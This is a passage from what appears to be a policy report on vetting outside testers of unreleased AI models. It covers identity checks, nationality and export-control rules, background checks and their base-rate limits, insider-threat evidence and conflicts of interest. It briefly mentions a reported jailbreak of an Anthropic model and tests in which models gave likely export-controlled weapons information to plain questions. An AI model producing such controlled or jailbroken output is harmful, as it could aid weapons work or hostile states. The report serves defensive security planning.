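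OpenAI also requires individual members to log in with a physical security key whose secret can't be copied. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Members who switch off the extra account security can lose their approval and have to prove their identity again to get it back. These rules make it much harder for a stranger to steal a verified account, but the owner can still lend someone the key.

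When an organisation applies, OpenAI approves the organisation, and its administrators decide which employees get access. Only organisations can apply for Red, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model requires a further approval and a list of permitted network addresses. OpenAI may therefore know less about the individuals using its most permissive cyber models than about a freelancer with Blue access. This can work if the employer has checked its staff well, but the employer's checks then matter more than OpenAI's.

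Anthropic and Google also rely on organisations to control which of their people get access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* moved from a single level of access to three tiers in October 2026, covering its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that approval goes to the organisation, which assigns it to a group of its people. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* checks the security history and ethical record of applicant organisations. Approved organisations may give access only to their internal security teams and must track each employee's use. Google and OpenAI forbid approved customers from sharing or reselling access.

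These schemes control who may use sensitive abilities, mainly for defence. They were not all built for red teamers, and a developer can't assume that a Daybreak member is suited to testing an unreleased model for biological dangers. OpenAI recruits such testers separately, through its network and its bounties, and has published much less about how it confirms their identities.

Identity checks also produce both false approvals and false rejections. OpenAI has admitted a technical fault in its verification of individual Blue members. It removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to apply again, but its notice doesn't give the number of accounts or describe the fault. Legitimate applicants can fail because of a blurry document or a selfie that doesn't match, and OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it. The scheme also isn't available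 in every region, so good testers in some countries can't use it.

Even the choice of documents involves a compromise. Anthropic refuses photocopies, which are easy to alter, but it also refuses mobile driving licences. NIST's rules allow digitally signed credentials, which can be better evidence than a photograph of a plastic card. OpenAI acknowledges that the information it collects from Daybreak applicants won't prevent all misuse, and keeps other safeguards for approved users.

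### Shared accounts and false employees

The simplest way to defeat identity proofing is to pass it honestly and then give someone else the account. Contracting platforms that supply people for AI training and evaluation are particularly exposed. People who can't get approved will pay for an account that is, and sellers have advertised approved accounts in Facebook groups. A buyer may only want paid work that the platform doesn't offer in their country, but a spy could buy the same account. The contractor in the Mythos Preview leak similarly reportedly let others use a legitimate login.

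The business magazine Inc. described a related failure in 2025, using internal documents from Scale AI, a large supplier of training data. Large numbers of unqualified contributors had joined a project that Scale ran for Google in 2023 and 2024, and some kept getting through after staff tried to remove them. Scale disputed the article and said it had safeguards to catch bad work before customers received it. Bad training data is a different harm from a leaked model, but in both cases the client doesn't know who is doing the work.

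Remote workers with false identities are a more serious threat, because some of them work for a hostile state. North Korea places computer specialists in foreign companies to earn money for its government. The worker typically applies with a stolen American identity, and the employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there keeps the laptop on so the worker can control it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of these laptops a laptop farm.

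Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm for North Korean IT workers from her home in Arizona. The US Justice Department said her scheme used 68 stolen identities, obtained jobs at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. In June 2025, prosecutors announced a separate case in which a group used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get work at over 100 companies. One of the group's overseas members gained access to files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, including data marked as subject to arms export controls.

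KnowBe4, a company that trains people to recognise online deception, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. It held four video interviews and ran a background check, which came back clean because the stolen identity belonged to a real American. The worker had also used AI to alter a stock photograph to support the false identity. KnowBe4 noticed the deception when the worker's new laptop began loading malware. It said the worker had not accessed any of its data.

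None of these people is known to have tested an unreleased AI model, but the same methods would work against a developer that recruits testers remotely. Comparing details with official records did not expose a stolen identity, and sending a laptop to an American address showed only that someone could receive it there. An IAL3 check would have required the worker to appear in person or send a convincing substitute, and repeating the physical match later would have made a substitute much harder to use. A developer could get some of the same benefit remotely by asking testers for a fresh face match at unpredictable times, though an accomplice willing to sit in front of the camera could still defeat it.

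### Nationality and the deemed-export rule

A tester's nationality matters because US export controls can apply even when information stays in the country. *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. Releasing it to someone abroad is an ordinary export.

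Most conversations with foreigners need no licence. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, a company needs one only if the information is controlled and sending it to that person's country would require a licence. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens, green card holders or protected refugees. An Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain counts as British, even while working in the United States. An American driving licence doesn't establish citizenship or immigration status, so a developer can check a tester's identity and still not know how the rule applies.

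"Technology" here means information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item, and a model's answer can qualify. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which questioned models from four leading US developers about several categories of military equipment. An expert in the arms rules judged that every model produced information likely to be controlled in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions without jailbreaks. They didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the tests were a proof of concept.

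Export rules exempt published information, and much of what a model produces is already public. But weapons-related evaluations test whether a model can produce something more useful. Suppose a developer asks a foreign chemist to test whether a model can work out an unpublished production method for a controlled chemical. If the model succeeds, the developer may have exported the method to the chemist's country. The developer needs any required licence before the chemist sees the answer, but nobody knows beforehand whether the answer will be controlled. The developer can be civilly liable for an unlicensed export even if it was unintentional.

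Companies in other industries manage this with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see controlled information and under what conditions. BIS looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-assessment in these plans. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that AI developers should adapt them by recording prompts and answers, since a model can create controlled information that was never in a file. These records help the developer find and report a violation but don't undo it.

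The plan can't replace a licence where the law requires one. Each application covers one foreign person, who has to stay away from the controlled work while the government decides. Under the separate rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the government's policy is to deny licences to Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that a developer may have to keep them out of some evaluations meant to produce weapons-related answers, but doesn't have to bar them from the model altogether.

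### The June 2026 letter

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, in any country, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order's terms were broad enough to cover a British evaluator in London as well as an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that the order also included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

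According to Reuters, the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The immediate cause was a reported jailbreak. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised the problem and that, in the administration's view, Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

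The order's legal basis was disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for treating a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also not previously treated remote access as an export, and BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that it was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power already. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

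A second letter, on June 26, restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, based on a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The withdrawal therefore did not settle the question of legal authority. Under a similar order, a developer that had not already confirmed its testers' nationalities would have had to stop all of them again, including Americans who could otherwise have kept working.

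### Passports or contacts

The case for restricting testers by nationality rests on the pressure governments can put on their citizens. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and any government can threaten a tester's relatives at home. Citizenship is also fairly easy to check, unlike a secret relationship with an intelligence officer. If one tester could give a hostile state an important cyber capability, officials may reasonably prefer such a rule even if it excludes many harmless people.

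However, nationality is a crude measure of this danger. It misses an American who needs money, and the deemed-export rule treats a new British citizen as British even if their family still lives in a higher-risk country. A strict nationality limit would also exclude a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. That figure covers researchers rather than testers, and some of them now hold US citizenship, but developers recruit many expert testers from the same group.

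An organisation can instead judge people by what they do and whom they deal with. One provision of the US arms regulations already allows some transfers after an organisation screens its employees for substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with government agents, and business ties. Just Security proposes checking status and official lists for most staff, reviewing the contacts of anyone who queries unreleased models or runs weapons-related evaluations, and scrutinising most closely those who could move the model weights. An outside tester doing the same work could reasonably face the same review.

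Judging testers by their contacts also has weaknesses, because a careful spy won't mention them and a private company has few ways to find out. Many immigrants phone home every week and visit every year, so a reviewer who treats ordinary family contact as suspicious will in effect reintroduce nationality limits. The government can help with information that companies lack, and a June 2026 presidential memorandum listed help with vetting among the things agencies could offer AI developers. There are no public data on how often AI testers of different nationalities misuse access, so both sides argue from plausible cases.

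For most testing, a tester's contacts and conduct are a better basis for vetting than nationality, because they relate more directly to the risk and don't exclude people for where they were born. Developers still need to know a tester's nationality when an evaluation could produce controlled information, because the law requires it.

### The privacy cost

Every stronger check creates a more valuable collection of personal data. A breach of the contracting company Mercor in spring 2026 exposed data about its applicants and clients. Mercor traced the attack to LiteLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to connect to AI models. The attackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data, including candidates' profiles, recorded video interviews and identity documents. They had a reason to exaggerate because they were selling the data, but companies like Mercor do collect the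 kinds of material they listed.

An applicant can change a stolen password but not their face or voice. A recorded interview shows how someone looks, speaks and describes their career, and with a passport scan it would help an impostor pass another company's checks. Applicants Mercor never hired face the same risk as those it hired.

Using a specialist means fewer companies hold the documents, but it concentrates them in one place. Anthropic leaves identity documents and selfies on Persona's systems and views them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Persona's contract lets it use the data to improve its fraud prevention. TechRadar reported that some Claude users worried that their data would be stored or used for other purposes, which Anthropic denied.

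In February 2026, security researchers found code for Persona's service openly readable on the web. The code described checking people against watchlists and searching for unfavourable news about them, as well as matching faces to documents. Persona's chief executive said that the exposed code was not a security vulnerability. It is still fair to ask whether people who agree to an identity check know how much else it may include. Documents held by contractors can also leak. In October 2025, Discord said that a breach at a customer service supplier may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

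A developer can limit the damage by keeping the result of a check and having the supplier delete the images soon afterwards. Deletion makes it harder to investigate an impostor later, and it conflicts with IAL3, which requires the service to keep a physical sample. It is still the better choice for a tester who has a few hours with a nearly finished chatbot. The developer has a stronger reason to keep the sample if the tester could copy the model's weights. Before asking for the sample, it should tell the tester who will hold it and for how long.

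## Background checks and how much they can predict

After confirming an applicant's identity, a developer can run a background check, which searches records and references for signs that the person may misuse access. The check uses past conduct, debts and associations to predict what the person will do with a model, whereas identity proofing only has to establish a present fact. There is less evidence that such predictions work than their popularity suggests.

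### What a check can include

The cheapest check compares a name with sanctions lists, which are government lists of people and organisations that companies may not deal with. A US developer that pays its testers has to do this anyway, because paying a listed person is generally illegal. Common names produce false matches, so the developer also needs each tester's date of birth. A clean result is weak evidence of good character, because very few spies or leakers are on a list beforehand.

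A criminal record search can find convictions for fraud, theft or hacking, but only in the countries searched. References can expose an invented career or a past breach of confidence, but applicants choose their own referees, and many former employers will confirm only dates and a job title. Financial checks look for debts that would make a bribe tempting or wealth the person can't explain. Reviewers may also ask about foreign contacts and outside business, but they depend largely on honest answers.

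A government security clearance combines all of these with intelligence and police files that no company can search. In the United States, agencies set the depth of the investigation by assessing how much damage someone in the position could do, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. The federal rule, eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, sorts national security positions into three grades on that basis. Investigators look at foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health, police records, finances and personal associations, according to a guide from the research organisation RAND.

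A developer can't get a security clearance for a freelance chemist just to test a commercial model, because the model isn't classified. As another RAND guide explains, an applicant needs a government agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information. If a tester already holds a clearance, that is useful evidence because they have passed a serious investigation, but the investigators were deciding whether to trust them with state secrets and may have done so years ago.

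| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Where it starts to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions lists | A legal bar on dealing with the person | Anyone governments haven't listed | Every tester, including AL1 with safeguards on |
| References and work history | Invented careers, past breaches of confidence | Anything referees won't mention | Any unreleased model for more than a few hours |
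| Criminal records | Convictions for fraud, theft or hacking | People nobody caught; records in other countries | AL2, and any access to a capable model without safeguards |
| Finances | Heavy debt, unexplained wealth | Anger, ideology, curiosity | AL3, and long access to the most dangerous unmitigated models |
| Foreign contacts and outside interests | Ties that give someone leverage | Ties the person hides | AL3, and weapons-related evaluations |
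| Government clearance | Concerns recorded in state files | Changes since the investigation | Classified tests, and weights a tester could copy |

The pairings in the last column are based on the harm each tester could do, and no regulator has prescribed them. For the few people who could move weights or disable safeguards, Just Security suggests applying the US guidelines for security clearances. Reviewers would use a detailed questionnaire to assess foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, and would keep checking after admission.

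### Rules for employees and rules that reach testers

Most published requirements for AI developers concern their own staff and the protection of weights. A typical example is the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It commits signatories to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. It also commits them to training in recognising insider threats and to "periodic personnel integrity testing", which it doesn't define. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers of the most advanced models.

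The code lists separate qualifications for independent external evaluators. They need expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, information security protocols, and, if they will see commercially confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The list doesn't include a background check. But the commitment to give evaluators adequate access is subject to the provision on insider checks, so a signatory can insist on checking an evaluator who would have access to the weights. That provision doesn't cover a virologist who uses a helpful-only model through a chat window. For that kind of access, the signatory has only a general duty to take appropriate security measures.

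RAND (2024) described five security levels for protecting model weights from increasingly capable attackers. At level 3, the developer checks the background of every employee and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Level 4 adds occasional integrity tests and a reliability programme for people with direct access, comparable to the one the US military runs for nuclear weapons duties. Only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialised in insider threats, and the report presents the levels as a way to calibrate security, not as a standard.

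At RAND's level 3, any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must have security that matches the developer's, which would cover a staffing firm or an evaluation organisation. At level 4, third parties never get access to the weights, however well they have been vetted. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), looked at the know-how behind the models, which people can give away in conversation. The experts consulted for the study thought that even weak adversaries could readily obtain this know-how through people. The study includes vetting to government standards among the measures for its top two levels, and warns that some of those measures may be impossible without government help.

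The most detailed private scheme is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by the non-profit SL5 Task Force, which works with AI developers on reaching RAND's highest security level. The draft assigns every position in a company to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for US clearance applicants, and the company checks it against sources it can lawfully use. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the applicant and the referees. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, those at the fourth must give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

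Under this draft, a visiting tester without the top level could enter the most sensitive rooms only with an escort. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is inherently limited and leave open whether it can ever be good enough against a determined state. They also haven't settled how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, which matters more for testing than for most work because developers recruit testers from many countries.

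Hurel and colleagues consider outside evaluators rather than employees. They list personnel security screening as a protection against model theft and third-party vetting as a protection against weaponisation, and make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for both. They also suggest that access could depend on a tester's clearance or the scope of the evaluation. They don't specify what the screening should cover. In May 2026, they noted that there was no shared international standard for third-party access.

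Job advertisements for the UK AI Security Institute have required the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. They have also stated a strong preference for candidates who can pass a counter-terrorist check, and some posts require a higher level of clearance. The counter-terrorist check and those above it normally require several years' residence in Britain, so a newly arrived specialist may be unable to pass regardless of their record. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and its staff are vetted under the federal system, in which the level of vetting depends on the post. A developer that gives either body a model relies on the outcome of this vetting without seeing anyone's file.

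#### Offers of government help

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, a period that ended in early October. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, as well as shared threat intelligence and joint red-team exercises. The memorandum doesn't require any agency to vet anyone, and it doesn't mention freelance testers or evaluation organisations. A company that joined might get help vetting only its own engineers.

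Such help would be most useful for checking foreign ties. It would do little to identify an ordinary leaker, who does not appear in intelligence files.

Voluntary commitments that leading US developers signed at the White House in September 2026 may lead to further rules. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Until they are published, it is unclear whether they will cover personnel, let alone outside testers.

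### The arithmetic of rare leakers

Whether a check is worth making depends on three numbers. The detection rate is the share of would-be leakers the check rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of honest applicants it rejects. The base rate is the share of all applicants who are would-be leakers.

In an invented example, 2 of 1,000 applicants would leak, so the base rate is 0.2%. The check has a detection rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 5%.

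| | Would leak | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 1 | about 50 | about 51 |
| Admitted | 1 | about 948 | about 949 |
| All applicants | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

The developer turns away about 50 honest people to stop one leaker. Among those it admits, the share of leakers falls from 0.2% to about 0.1%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate, the share of leakers among the admitted is

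*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

Because *b* is so small, the result depends almost entirely on *d*. A detection rate of 90% would bring the share down to about 0.02%. Cutting false rejections from 5% to 1% would hardly change that share, but 40 fewer honest people would be rejected.

The check can be worth using even though 98% of the people it rejects are harmless. If the developer picks 20 testers at random from those it could admit, the chance that at least one of them would leak is about 3.9% without the check and 2.1% with it. A company may gladly turn away about 50 honest applicants for that reduction if the testers could leak a copy of the weights, but doing so would be absurd if they could leak only an early look at a video generator. Leaving aside the cost of the check itself, the check is worthwhile here only if a leak does at least 2,700 times or so as much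 harm as turning away one honest applicant, because the 50 rejections lower the chance of a leak by less than two percentage points. If the developer admitted everyone who passed instead of only 20 people, that figure would be about 50.

The harm from false positives also depends on how the developer responds to an adverse result. If it questions the people who are flagged instead of rejecting them outright, and the questioning clears nine in ten of the honest ones, it loses 5 honest people instead of 50. The questioning takes time, and a skilled liar may still pass.

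The US National Research Council did a similar calculation in its 2003 report, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*. It imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. With the test set to catch 80% of spies, 8 would fail, along with 1,598 innocent people. With the test set to reduce false positives, only 39 innocent people would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

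A background check may be more or less accurate than a polygraph, but the problem the council described affects any imperfect test for something rare. For AI testers, the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate are all unknown. Developers disclose few incidents, so the base rate is a guess. Measuring the detection rate would require knowing which rejected applicants would have leaked, and the developer can't find that out because it never gave them access.

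### Signs that come before insider acts

In 2005 Keeney and colleagues, working for the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders and found that 30% of the insiders had previously been arrested. Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012 that between 30% and 41% of young Americans had been arrested by the age of 23. The two groups differ in age and sex, so the comparison is rough, but on these figures a search of criminal records for past arrests would barely help to distinguish saboteurs from other people.

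In studies of ordinary workplaces, criminal records predicted misconduct in some cases but not others. Roberts and colleagues (2007) followed 930 people in New Zealand from childhood and found that convictions in adolescence didn't predict misconduct at work in their twenties. Minor, Persico and Weiss (2018) found that US call-centre employees with criminal records tended to stay longer in the job, but in sales work they were more likely to be dismissed for misconduct. None of these people handled dangerous technology. The results suggest that a developer should ask what an offence was and how long ago it happened. A recent conviction for selling stolen data, for example, is more relevant to a tester's job than a teenage arrest.

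Behaviour at work looks more informative than old records. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the saboteurs had behaved unusually at work beforehand, and most had a grievance. NIST says in guidance reproduced by Thiergart and colleagues that there is compelling evidence that disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on cases where employees were convicted of taking data out. In almost 40% of them, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, but in most there is no record of anyone noticing anything.

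These studies are all weakened by starting with people who were caught and looking back. Colleagues interviewed after an arrest remember odd behaviour they would otherwise have forgotten, and the researchers seldom count how many loyal employees behave the same way. Suppose 80% of leakers show a grievance beforehand and so do 10% of honest people. Among the 1,000 people in the earlier example, one or two of those with a grievance would be leakers and about 100 would not. A complaint is a reason for a manager to talk to someone, but excluding people on that basis would mostly punish them for complaining, which is an especially bad idea in a programme meant to collect criticism.

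A more basic difficulty is that people may decide to do harm only after they have been checked. In 2013 the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure published a study of more than 120 insider cases. Only 6% of the insiders had joined the organisation intending to abuse their access, while 76% made that decision on their own after joining and 15% were recruited or exploited by someone else once inside. If AI testers are similar, even a perfect check of intentions on the first day would miss most of the people who later do harm. Some of these people would already have shown warning signs, such as debts, but others acquire the motive afterwards, as in the protest by artists who tested Sora.

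Outside testers may differ from the British insiders, nearly nine in ten of whom were permanent staff. A freelancer who works on a model for two weeks has less time to develop a grievance, but also less loyalty to begin with and no colleagues to notice a change. A firm such as METR sees its evaluators regularly and can act on what it sees, whereas a developer may exchange only a few emails with a network member who works five hours a year. For testers with so little contact, a fresh check before each assignment is a poor substitute for a colleague's attention, but it is better than relying on an approval from three years ago.

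#### Deterrence

Advocates of screening reply that its main benefit is deterring some people with bad intentions from applying, which a count of rejected applicants doesn't measure. In the invented example, suppose the prospect of a check deters one of the two leakers from applying, and the check still has an even chance of catching the other. The expected share of leakers among those admitted is then about 0.05%, half what it would be if the check deterred no one, but no record would show that deterrence had lowered it.

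RAND reports that at least some kinds of integrity test have deterred employee misconduct, although how well they predict it is unclear. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph screening might deter spies and prompt confessions, although it rejected the test's accuracy. It also warned that officials who trust an inaccurate test may relax other precautions.

How far deterrence carries over to AI testing is uncertain. A form that asks for referees can put off an opportunist who wants a free look at a new model, but a foreign intelligence service will send someone with a clean record. Deterrence before admission also does nothing about people who had no plan to misuse their access when they applied, and they were the majority in the British study. Such people will be deterred only if they expect to be caught during the work itself.

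### How banks and bounty platforms check testers

Companies have let outsiders attack their systems for decades, and a bank's testers could do as much damage as most AI testers. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework under which financial firms hire specialists to attack their live systems as real criminals and spies would. Its guidance on choosing a supplier calls for background checks on the testers and leaves these to the supplier.

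The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) turned much of this practice into law from January 2025. For the most demanding tests, financial firms may use only testers "of the highest suitability and reputability". The testers must have proven expertise and either accreditation or a formal code of conduct. They also need an independent assurance or audit of how they manage the work's risks, and insurance covering misconduct and negligence. The detailed rules require a supplier to give the financial firm CVs and at least five references from earlier assignments. The team must include a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each.

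DORA's rules put more weight on a track record than on criminal record checks. Five earlier clients who would hire the same team again are evidence of both skill and discretion, and insurers have their own reasons to ask about past trouble. AI developers could copy much of this for evaluation organisations. The EU's AI code already asks evaluators for expertise, security and confidentiality, but not for insurance or client references. This approach suits individuals poorly, since a biologist who has never tested an AI model has no earlier clients and can't easily buy insurance. The rules also don't come with published evidence that they prevent misconduct.

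Bounty platforms connect companies with freelance hackers, and some offer vetting as an option. Members of HackerOne's Clear group have passed identity and criminal background checks, and a customer can restrict a sensitive programme to them while leaving other programmes open to anyone. Bugcrowd offers something similar, while Synack checks everyone before they join. Anthropic ran a jailbreak bounty through HackerOne in 2024, so at least one AI developer has already worked with a company that could supply checked testers.

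In 2022 the bug bounty platform HackerOne discovered that an employee had been reading customers' confidential vulnerability reports and claiming the flaws as personal discoveries to collect extra rewards. A customer that asked only about the hackers' backgrounds would have overlooked the staff who handled their findings. An AI developer should also ask about the background of anyone at a contractor who can read testers' transcripts.

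#### The Trenchant executive

Peter Williams had been vetted about as thoroughly as the security industry can manage. He was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies, and according to press reports he had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of these tools over three years and selling them to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. Williams received about $1.3 million, while the US Justice Department put his employer's loss at $35 million. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to just over seven years in prison.

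The tools resemble a universal jailbreak in being compact, easy to copy and worth far more to a hostile buyer than to an honest finder. Williams didn't need to lie about his identity or career, and any reviewer would have counted his past work in his favour. He would probably have passed a check at hiring, because he seems to have started stealing only later. A review of his finances during those three years might have found something, since he spent the money on luxury watches, jewellery and a house. But a well-paid executive can also own expensive watches honestly.

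Williams's career shows that holding a trusted post is not a reason to stop checking someone, or to give a senior person wider access than the job requires. One case can't show that clearances fail in general, and nobody publishes the cases in which an investigation turned away a future thief.

### Legal limits

The law limits which checks a developer can run. Most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. The report generally can't include convictions more than seven years old. Another California law restricts employers' use of credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade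 secrets.

ICRAA defines employment purposes in terms of hiring or keeping someone "as an employee", so it is arguable whether the law covers a freelance tester. A cautious company will follow the procedure for both employees and contractors, because it costs little and lawsuits over who counts as an employee are common in California.

The requirement to share the report causes the most trouble for security checks. Just Security quotes the Senate testimony of Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage. Lyons argued that ICRAA can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see counterintelligence assessments of themselves. A spy who reads one learns what investigators know and perhaps how they know it. Just Security proposes two remedies. Government agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the company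 only a recommendation, and NSPM-11 might help with this. Alternatively, Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

Keeping the reasons for a rejection secret can harm honest applicants. If most of the people a check rejects are honest, as in the earlier arithmetic, most of those who never learn the reason will be honest too. Background reports sometimes mix up people with the same name, and an analyst can mistake a cousin's employer for a tie to a foreign army. Only the applicant is likely to spot such errors. Even the US clearance system normally lets rejected applicants appeal and gives them as full a written explanation as national security permits. A company acting on a government recommendation it can't explain would treat its testers worse than the government treats its own applicants.

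European law restricts the use of criminal records more tightly. Under Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a private company may process data about convictions only where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. An applicant's consent isn't enough by itself. National rules differ, so a developer may be able to ask for a criminal record certificate in one country but not in another. The EU's AI code is voluntary and doesn't obviously solve this. A company that commits under the code to checking contractors still needs a national law that lets it look at their convictions.

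In Britain, most employers can see only unspent convictions, which are those too recent or serious for the law to disregard. Fuller checks are reserved for listed occupations such as work with children, which don't include testing AI models. A developer with testers in California, Berlin and London will therefore hold three different kinds of file. Demanding the fullest check from everyone would break the law in some places, and treating a thin file as suspicious would penalise people for where they live. The developer can ask the same questions about past work everywhere and contact references itself. If it is inclined to reject an applicant, it can tell them what it found and let them respond before it decides.

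## Declaring and handling conflicts of interest

A tester with a clean record can still have a reason to slant a report or a way to profit from what they see. Few public records show who advises an AI company or holds its shares, so a developer mostly has to ask testers about such ties.

A conflict of interest can bias what a tester reports and tempt them to exploit what they learn. A second expert can recheck a biased report, but rechecking can't undo the sale of a secret, so the two dangers need different remedies.

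| Tie | How it could bias the report | How it could tempt the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Work for a rival developer | Overstating the model's failures | Telling the rival about abilities, methods or launch dates |
| Shares or bets whose value depends on a release | Playing down a flaw that would delay the release, or exaggerating one | Trading before the public knows |
| Funding from the developer under test | Softening criticism to keep the work | Little direct temptation |
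| A product that sells jailbreaks or defences | Overstating the problem the product solves | Keeping a finding for the product |
| Obligations to a foreign state | Leaving out a flaw the state could use | Passing on the flaw, or dangerous knowledge |

The direction of the bias depends on what the tester stands to gain. A shareholder gains from a good report, while someone who has bet that the model won't come out before June gains from a bad one. Funding from the developer mainly threatens the report's honesty rather than its confidentiality, because a firm that depends on a developer's fees has a strong reason to keep that developer's secrets. A developer that worried only about leaks would therefore be comfortable with the testers whose findings the public has least reason to trust.

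### Betting on inside knowledge

Prediction markets are websites where people bet on future events, such as whether a company will release a model by a certain date. They let someone profit from a secret without finding a buyer for it. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that two of the best known, Polymarket and Kalshi, have courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets carry a useful signal.

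OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether they concerned a model release. In May, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with using confidential information to win more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. Those bets were on search trends, according to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The engineer's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

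Both were employees, and the nearest parallel to an outside tester is an auditor, who also learns a client's secrets by invitation. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) covers a case that was still only an accusation in September. No AI tester is publicly known to have bet on a release, but many testers learn roughly when a model will launch and how good it is, which is enough to win some of these bets.

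METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists forecasting on public prediction markets among the easy ways for its own staff to make a mistake. Some people in AI forecast as a hobby and could reveal confidential information by accident. OpenAI's published contract excerpts forbid assessors to use confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise" except to do the work. That would cover a bet based on such information, but a tester might not think of it unless the developer asked about bets directly.

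### What a declaration asks

Researchers who receive US federal health funding must declare their financial interests, and AI developers can borrow much of the procedure. Anivive's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026) applies the federal rule at a drug company. Its researchers declare an interest in a publicly traded company if their shares and the past 12 months' payments from it together exceed $5,000. For a private company, they declare payments above $5,000 and any shares at all. The interests of a spouse and dependent children also count.

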